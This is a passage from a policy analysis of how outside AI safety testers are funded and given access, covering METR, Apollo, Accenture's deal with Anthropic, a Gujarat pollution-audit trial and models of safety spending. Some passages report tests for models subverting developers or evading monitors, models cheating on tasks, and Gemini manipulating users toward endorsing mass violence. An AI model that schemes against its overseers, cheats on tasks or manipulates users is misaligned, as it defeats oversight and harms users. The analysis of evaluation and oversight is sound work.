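AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, has nearly the same policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for an AVERI audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation.

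Free credits are a smaller problem than they may seem. The credits METR used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of what donors promised it in 2026. METR could probably afford to pay for such credits itself, although its full bill would be higher because it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. However, it could not have bought OpenAI's private transcripts at any price.

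#### Donors who own shares in developers

The donors may also have conflicts of interest. Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence and point to its links with people who work for or have invested in Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Some of the money for outside testers comes from people who have also invested in Anthropic. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round. His fortune supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes,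 including its $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI.

These donors invested in 2021 but may have since sold their shares or given them away. METR's list also names many other donors and gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

A donor with $500 million in Anthropic shares would lose $5 million if a critical report lowered the price by 1%, which could be more than the donor's grant. The same donor might gain from a critical report on OpenAI. The main concern is therefore that such a donor would want reports to be gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals, rather than gentle on every company.

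METR doesn't appear to be protecting Anthropic in its recent work. It found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR then said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. One uncomfortable report can't rule out subtler influence, for example on which questions METR studies, but there is no public evidence that a donor has tried to change a METR finding.

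#### Gifts from AI employees

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and ChinaTalk expects newly rich employees to be a large source of safety philanthropy in 2027. METR's rule prevents it from accepting much of this money while the donors still work there. The rule on its website doesn't mention former employees, and it's unclear how METR treats employees' gifts to pooled funds whose managers choose the recipients. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's. Other testers may be less strict, and the tester most willing to take employees' money could grow fastest.

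Such gifts would make testing budgets grow along with AI companies. An employee with $20 million in shares who gives away a tenth donates $2 million, or $4 million if the shares double. Testers' funding has been falling behind developers' spending, and these gifts could slow that.

If AI shares instead halved in value, those gifts would halve too, perhaps just as developers were looking to cut budgets. A tester with many such donors would also depend on people who get richer when AI development succeeds commercially, even if none of them ever asked the tester for anything.

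### Government budgets

A government doesn't need a developer's money, can choose its own testers, and may be able to act on what they find. METR can publish a worrying result, but only the White House got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Anthropic itself would prefer evaluators to have government or pooled funding in the long run and proposed this in a June 2026 policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

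Placing six testers inside each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would cost about $15 million a year in pay alone, at the top salary METR advertised in summer 2026. CAISI's entire budget is at most $10 million. The UK institute could afford the testers, but the developers are mostly American and the British government has frozen the institute's budget.

Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI, want their national companies to win, and get into disputes with particular developers, as the US Department of Defense did with Anthropic. A government-funded tester may feel pressure to treat a favoured company leniently or an unpopular one harshly. Officials can also keep findings they dislike secret, though secrecy is sometimes justified when a finding concerns weapons or hacking.

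METR is not part of a government, but it takes some money from the UK institute and the EU AI Office. Having more funders makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but none of them can order a developer to admit METR's staff.

### Payment by the developer

Apollo Research disagrees with METR about fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators should be fairly paid and says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market price. It wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have, and thinks other ways of paying may become promising later.

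To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

These rules address the most blatant problems, but they can't stop a developer from hiring a different tester next time. Banning fees that depend on the results doesn't change d in the formula, because the developer can still reward a lenient report with another contract.

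Charging developers has advantages, though. When METR works for free, its donors subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. A tester that charges can also take on more work when developers want it, without first persuading a foundation to fund it. If every tester followed METR's policy, the amount of outside testing would depend on how much donors and governments gave.

#### Anthropic and Accenture

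On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced the largest plan of this kind, under which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The $1 billion in headlines about the plan is therefore each company's expected investment, not a fee paid to Accenture, and neither company has promised the full sum. Some of the money may go to hiring and training instead of testing Claude.

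If both companies invest that much, they will spend at least $400 million a year between them. The earlier total for nonprofits, government bodies and Vals AI was about $254 million, even with every multi-year promise counted as a single year's money. A developer and a firm it pays would then provide more than 60% of the combined sum.

Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt AI, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty found Claude unsafe for some business use, the finding could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company.

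On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation plan, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and nothing suggests that Anthropic will pay more for favorable findings, but Accenture clearly fails the condition on other commercial business.

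Accenture's business with Anthropic also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standard for evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so "depend" may be too strong a word, but it has a lot to lose with 30,000 people trained on Anthropic's product. Financial auditing had a similar problem, and since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

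Still, Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, which few safety nonprofits do, and its clients would blame it for a model that failed them. The agreement also lets it work for other developers and lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators. Faculty may be a good choice for testing whether Claude is reliable in a bank's back office, but it is a less convincing one for deciding whether Anthropic should delay a model when Accenture's consultants are waiting to sell it.

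### What evaluators may do at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic acknowledges that no standard yet exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so each developer sets its own terms. Before METR's arrangement became public in October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic then became more open in them.

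METR funds its own work at Anthropic. The best comparison is between its team there and Apollo's team at OpenAI, because each has six people and examines risks from the developer's own models.

| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models (some unreleased), training checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
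| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff, and OpenAI has to know before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, with no veto over findings | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
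| Reply to a redaction | METR can question it publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Apollo's assessment lasts four months and tests four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer, according to Mowshowitz.

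The rule on interviews is the most restrictive part. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing office rumours about OpenAI, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that might embarrass the company.

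OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitoring may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

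OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. A firm that hopes for a takeover offer has reason to please potential buyers. Its refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, although OpenAI or another developer could make a better offer.

#### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

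In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

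Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it has given the four organisations very different amounts of time and access. If OpenAI can reject individual researchers, a tester may leave the researchers most critical of the company off its team without being asked.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made a related criticism. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access and aren't there "to do a specific job", and he thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. His role gave him inside knowledge of the earlier investigation, but he isn't a neutral witness, because OpenAI has since fired him and two other safety employees.

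OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

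The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI's are so much narrower than those METR had at Anthropic a month earlier, which OpenAI could have copied. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome a voluntary assessment and to say that it falls short of what Altman promised.

METR has more access than Anthropic's other outside evaluators, so comparing its position with OpenAI's whole programme would still favour Anthropic. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third tier, which METR is in, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Its terms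 for publishing are therefore stricter than Apollo's at OpenAI.

#### What redaction removes

METR's study of Anthropic's speed-up shows how much a developer can remove from a report even without a veto. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Readers need that analysis more than almost anything else in the report to judge whether the trend will continue, though competitors would probably want it too.

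The redactions resulted from the terms of METR's access, not from Anthropic's money, since donors paid for METR's work. METR would have faced the same conflict however much funding it had.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners also keep secrets from the public, but they report their findings to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR reports to Anthropic, which already has the information, and to the public, which gets a redacted version. If a government body could read the full report, redactions would hide less from those able to act on it.

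An evaluator's independence can also make a developer less willing to share information. A tester that works for several developers depends less on any one of them, but Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because it fears leaks to those other companies. METR does not share the embedded team's information even with its own researchers on other Anthropic projects. Technical safeguards may also help. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens proposes secure enclaves (protected computing environments) on AVERI's site as a middle ground between sharing everything and nothing.

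### A central pool, and the Gujarat trial

When developers pool their funding, they still pay for testing but no longer choose the testers. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale, and Anthropic includes it in the arrangement it prefers for the long term. The best evidence that this might work comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required some polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed the system for 233 plants chosen at random from a group of 473.

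The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then visited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

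Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

Random assignment brought d in the formula close to zero, because a soft report no longer won an auditor more work. The repeat visits raised p. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much the central pool would have achieved on its own. A pool for AI testing without repeat checks might achieve much less.

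The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments to measure it, so a second engineer could show that the first had been wrong. Two competent AI testers can disagree without either being dishonest. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. Testers would need to agree on a method before a repeat check could expose a softened report.

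There is also no sign that AI testers falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to fail in milder ways, such as choosing an easier question, accepting a narrow scope or wording a conclusion gently. Paying testers from a pool could reduce the incentive for all of these failings, but they would be harder to detect than a made-up pollution reading.

Random assignment would also be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors able to do similar work. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a specialist in biological weapons can't stand in for a specialist in scheming. Testers would have to be randomly assigned within each speciality, where there may be only two or three qualified teams. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, but a pool would still be limited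 to the qualified teams that exist.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat trial and AI testing is access. Audits in Gujarat were legally required. If a pool assigned METR to an AI developer that didn't want it, METR couldn't do the testing unless the developer was required to give it access. The trial is still good evidence that an auditor may tell a company what it wants to hear when that company chooses and pays the auditor.

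A pool would need rules for who runs it and how much each developer pays. If developers ran it, testers would have to please them as a group instead of individually, which would be only a partial improvement. A fee for each new model would be simple, but developers could avoid it by calling a new model an update. A fee based on computing costs would be harder to avoid. A 0.1% fee on the $90 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending, based on current rates and plans, would raise $90 million a year and grow with their spending.

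### What laws can and can't pay for

Most outside testing still happens because a developer agrees to it. Signatories of the White House accord can drop their pledge without breaking any law, and the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. California's new registry will help companies find an AI auditor but won't require them to hire one.

A legal duty to undergo independent testing would create steady demand. Developers would have to budget for testing, testers could hire with some confidence that the work would continue, and careful developers would no longer lose time to rivals that skip testing. The duty could also guarantee testers access to developers' models, which donations and voluntary contracts can't do.

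A law requiring developers to pay for audits of their own models would still leave some work unfunded. A developer would have little reason to pay for new tests that everyone can use, for training evaluators whom a rival might hire, or for repeat checks on the auditor it has chosen. The requirement also wouldn't fund testing of models from foreign developers outside the law's reach. Donors and governments would have to keep funding that work, or the law would have to add a fee to cover it.

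An audit requirement that let developers choose and pay their own auditors would also repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state required audits and the plants paid for them, but most plants that exceeded the particulate limit still passed.

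## How much testing and safety work would be enough

Lawmakers who required outside testing would still have to decide how much of it developers should pay for. They can't work that out from the size of the spending gap, because inspecting something usually costs far less than building it. If a surveyor charges $500 to check a $500,000 house, the fee is 0.1% of the price, and few people would think that too little. METR's $71 million is a larger share of Anthropic's annualised computing bill.

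A better test is whether another dollar of testing would reduce expected harm by more than a dollar. Suppose a serious accident would cost $50 billion in total, as in the earlier two-developer example, and testing lowers the chance of an accident as follows.

| Yearly spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm prevented by the last $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | |
| $50 million | 0.60% | $200 million |
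| $100 million | 0.44% | $80 million |
| $150 million | 0.38% | $30 million |

Of these budgets, $100 million is the best. Spending $150 million would still prevent $310 million of harm in total, but the last $50 million would prevent only $30 million of it. The best amount doesn't depend directly on the developer's own budget. It is $100 million whether that is 1% of a $10 billion development budget or 0.25% of a $40 billion one, unless the bigger budget produces a model that is more dangerous or harder to test.

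Nobody knows the figures in the middle column for frontier AI, so some people have chosen a target share by judgement, and economists have built models using assumed figures.

### Proposed shares

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. It argues that training bigger models won't by itself solve problems such as overseeing a very capable model, and that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. These points support a large increase, but they would support a quarter or a half equally well, and the paper gives no calculation for the one-third figure.

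A third of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 would be $6.4 billion, about 25 times the earlier total for outside testers. Most of it would probably not pay for testing, because the paper's list of research needs includes making models more reliable, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias and defending against misuse, as well as evaluating dangerous capabilities.

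In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the publication requirement is meant to deter developers from mislabelling their work. If a developer has to publish its code and results, any capability work it passes off as safety research also helps its rivals. However, developers would keep their best code out of these experiments, which could make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little damage even if all of it went to capabilities,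 and raising it once the system works.

The 25% applies to all of a developer's computing, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its R&D compute. If R&D used half of Anthropic's computing, the 6% would be 3% of the total, and the proposal would require about eight times that share. But the proposal's percentages are examples in a plan for slowing AI down, and they aren't based on an estimate of how much safety research is worth doing.

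The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with each company spending whatever it needs to stay below that limit. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* similarly suggests encouraging companies to move resources to safety or customers only after automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Both approaches avoid heavy spending when the danger is small, but they first require testing by someone who can measure the danger.

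### Jones's model of existential risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to derive the right amount. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much income people would give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, if they cared only about their own lives. In simple form, his answer is:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

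US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is around 180. Jones uses a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

This comes to roughly $500 billion a year, which is about 1.8% of U.S. GDP, or $1,500 per American. It is more than five times what Anthropic and OpenAI together are spending on computing at current rates and plans.

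Jones's full model adds diminishing returns. In its baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
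|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The assumption about effectiveness drives these results. Jones finds that spending anything at all is worthwhile only if:

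ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay, in years of income, to eliminate the removable risk. This condition applies the dollar-for-dollar test to the first dollar spent. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

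Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. For ξ, he treated every value from 0 to 0.99 as equally likely, and he had no record of past safety research from which to judge which values were realistic. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

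The size of the risk is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine its incentives to help or harm them. If such reasoning lowered the estimated risk from 1% to 0.1%, the optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on very low estimates of that risk. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But its calculation compares risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so the 10% figure is the value of guaranteed safety, which nobody can buy. It doesn't measure how much risk an additional dollar of research would remove.

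### Gan's model of computing

Gan's estimate that early safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% comes from a model of a single developer. The developer initially puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At full speed, its AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

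Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the risk at each later moment by e^(−S). In the baseline, the amount of knowledge gained each month is:

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

When safety's share of computing, s, is 5%, eight months of learning halve the risk from then on. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

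Safety work reduces risk more when it is done early. If the developer takes computing from customers and holds safety's share at 14.8% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. If safety instead starts with more than a third of the computing and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage, and customers lose less by giving up computing while the models are still weak.

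Gan took the main risk figures (the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 40% chance under strict safety regulation) from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and said it was highly uncertain. He then set the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. This choice makes safety research so productive in the model, and it applies an estimate for a whole system of regulation to a pause.

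Gan assumed the starting shares, the diminishing returns and the way risk rises with capability. Anthropic's accounts give some support for one other input, a doubling of computing every six months, though Gan calls that a fast case. So the model is calibrated mostly to one group's judgements, and he says its numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

The same assumptions about learning produce both falls in the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14%, so the second is not separate evidence. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period as H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, a cut of about 49% in both.

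The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once the AI reaches its final level. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model takes the amount customers sacrifice as given and finds the best way to use it, so it doesn't determine how much is enough. But Gan's results for larger sacrifices show how quickly the returns diminish.

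| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Average reduction for each further 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 2.1 points |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 0.65 points |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 0.17 points |

Combined with Jones's value of life, these figures lead to the extreme conclusion that even the last row passes the dollar-for-dollar test. If AI services were worth as much as the entire US economy, giving up another 1% of them for 18 months would cost about $1,300 per American, while lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.17 percentage points would be worth $17,000. The last row would fail if safety research were about 13 times less effective at that point than Gan assumes, and there is no data to rule that out.

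Gan also asks whether the extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, taking it from customers is better if they can use the computing that research frees up once the AI is finished. Taking it from research is better when capability research starts with more than 64% of computing. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

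### What other industries pay for oversight

Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. The Federal Register gives the fee for fiscal year 2026 as $4,682,003 for an application that requires clinical data. Application fees provide a fifth of the review programme's fee revenue, and annual fees of $442,213 provide the rest. Divided among full-price applications, all the fee revenue comes to about $23 million each. For a drug that cost $1 billion to develop, the application fee would be about 0.5% of development costs and the $23 million would be 2.3%.

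The FDA expects about $1.52 billion in base revenue from these fees in fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is six times the earlier total for outside AI testers. The full cost of drug review is higher because Congress also funds it, as BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's association, points out.

But the FDA mostly reviews evidence from clinical trials that drug companies run and pay for, whereas METR often runs its own tests. If we counted the trials as testing, the drug industry's share would be many times larger. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market, so its reviews have more force than a report the developer can ignore.

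Other kinds of oversight are no better as comparisons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour for reviewing a reactor and charges operating reactors an annual fee. That fee is a much smaller share of the reactor's construction cost than of a year's electricity sales, so the choice of denominator matters as much as it does for METR. A reactor's owner can also spread the cost of a licence over decades, while a frontier model may have a successor within months. Financial auditors also charge mainly for their time, and people usually compare their fees with the client's revenue. But auditors check accounts against established rules, while AI testers are still inventing many of their tests.

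In all three industries, the fees depend largely on the work involved. The FDA, for example, sets its rates by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects. The same approach for AI would mean deciding which models need which tests and adding up the cost, instead of starting from a percentage of developers' spending.

Aviation regulators start from the level of risk they will accept. According to the AI Futures Project, the US limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. The group's example limit for AI is 1% per month, or about 14 in a million per hour. That is nearly 14,000 times as high, for a far worse outcome. The group acknowledges that 1% is enormously high but thinks even that might be extremely difficult to achieve. Bringing AI anywhere near aviation's standard could cost far more than the drug fees suggest.

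### What this implies for outside testing

The targets and models all concern safety work at large, and none of them says how much should go to outside testers. Testing doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on the result. A rough value for one outside test is:

value = f × m × a × h

Here f is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, m is the chance that outside testers find it but the developer's own testers would not, a is the chance that the developer then fixes it, and h is the harm the flaw would cause. With a 2% chance of a flaw, a 30% chance that only the outside testers find it, a 50% chance of a fix and $50 billion of harm, the test is worth $150 million. If the chance of a fix is only 5%, the test is worth $15 million. A law that made developers fix serious flaws could therefore add more value than a larger testing budget.

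Some outside tests have led a developer to change its model. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has a reason to stress the success, and less compliance in a test doesn't necessarily mean less harm in the world.

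The dollar-for-dollar test gives some idea of whether the whole field should grow. Doubling the earlier total would cost another $254 million a year. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by about half a percentage point, which is a large reduction to expect from testers whose advice developers can ignore. The test is much easier to pass if we count the risk of extinction. The $254 million is about 75 cents per American, and at $10 million per life, it is worth spending to lower each American's chance of dying by one in 13 million. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same reasoning would justify almost any project that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

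Testing also provides information for deciding how much to spend on safety. In Jones's model, the best amount ranges from nothing to a large part of GDP, depending mainly on how big the risk is and how well spending reduces it. Outside testers can help estimate the size of the risk by measuring what AI models can do and how they behave. They can say less about how well safety research works, unless they test models before and after developers apply a new method.

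Gan notes that if developers had to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety, outside auditors would have to check how each developer divides its computing and whether its safety research also makes models more capable. In his simulations, knowing whether safety research improves capabilities is more valuable than knowing whether it is unproductive, because it changes how much safety work the developer can do. Anthropic says in its filing that it assesses computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it would first have to keep more detailed records.

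Even if much more testing is worth paying for, testers couldn't use the money all at once. Spending 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's $90 billion on outside testing would cost $900 million a year, enough for nearly 13 funding rounds like METR's. METR's staff has grown by at most about 43% a year since March 2024. At that rate, growing tenfold would take about six and a half years. New organisations could speed this up, but they would need the same scarce people.

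Testers could use computing faster. At the pace of METR's Hugging Face investigation, fifty people would use nearly $280 million of computing in 250 working days. Developers could supply it under the AI Futures Project's proposal, which would let them meet part of their safety minimum by donating computing to outside nonprofits. But more computing also produces more output for people to check, and METR's investigators already had more than they could read.

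Some useful work is cheap. Founders Pledge says that the same model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the conditions. The charity gave only $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which had already built a standard format for reporting results. CAISI has adopted that format. Better records make existing tests more useful without requiring many more evaluators.

Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. For example, a funder could promise $5 million for a set of month-long tasks that meets an agreed standard and pay only if someone delivers it, so the money wouldn't be spent before somebody could use it well.

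Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI themselves. They would make developers prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, with government experts and outside auditors checking the evidence. This resembles drug review and would need fewer outside evaluators than repeating every test. But reviewers who see only the developer's evidence could miss what METR found on its third visit to OpenAI, so some of the money should still pay for outsiders to run their own tests.
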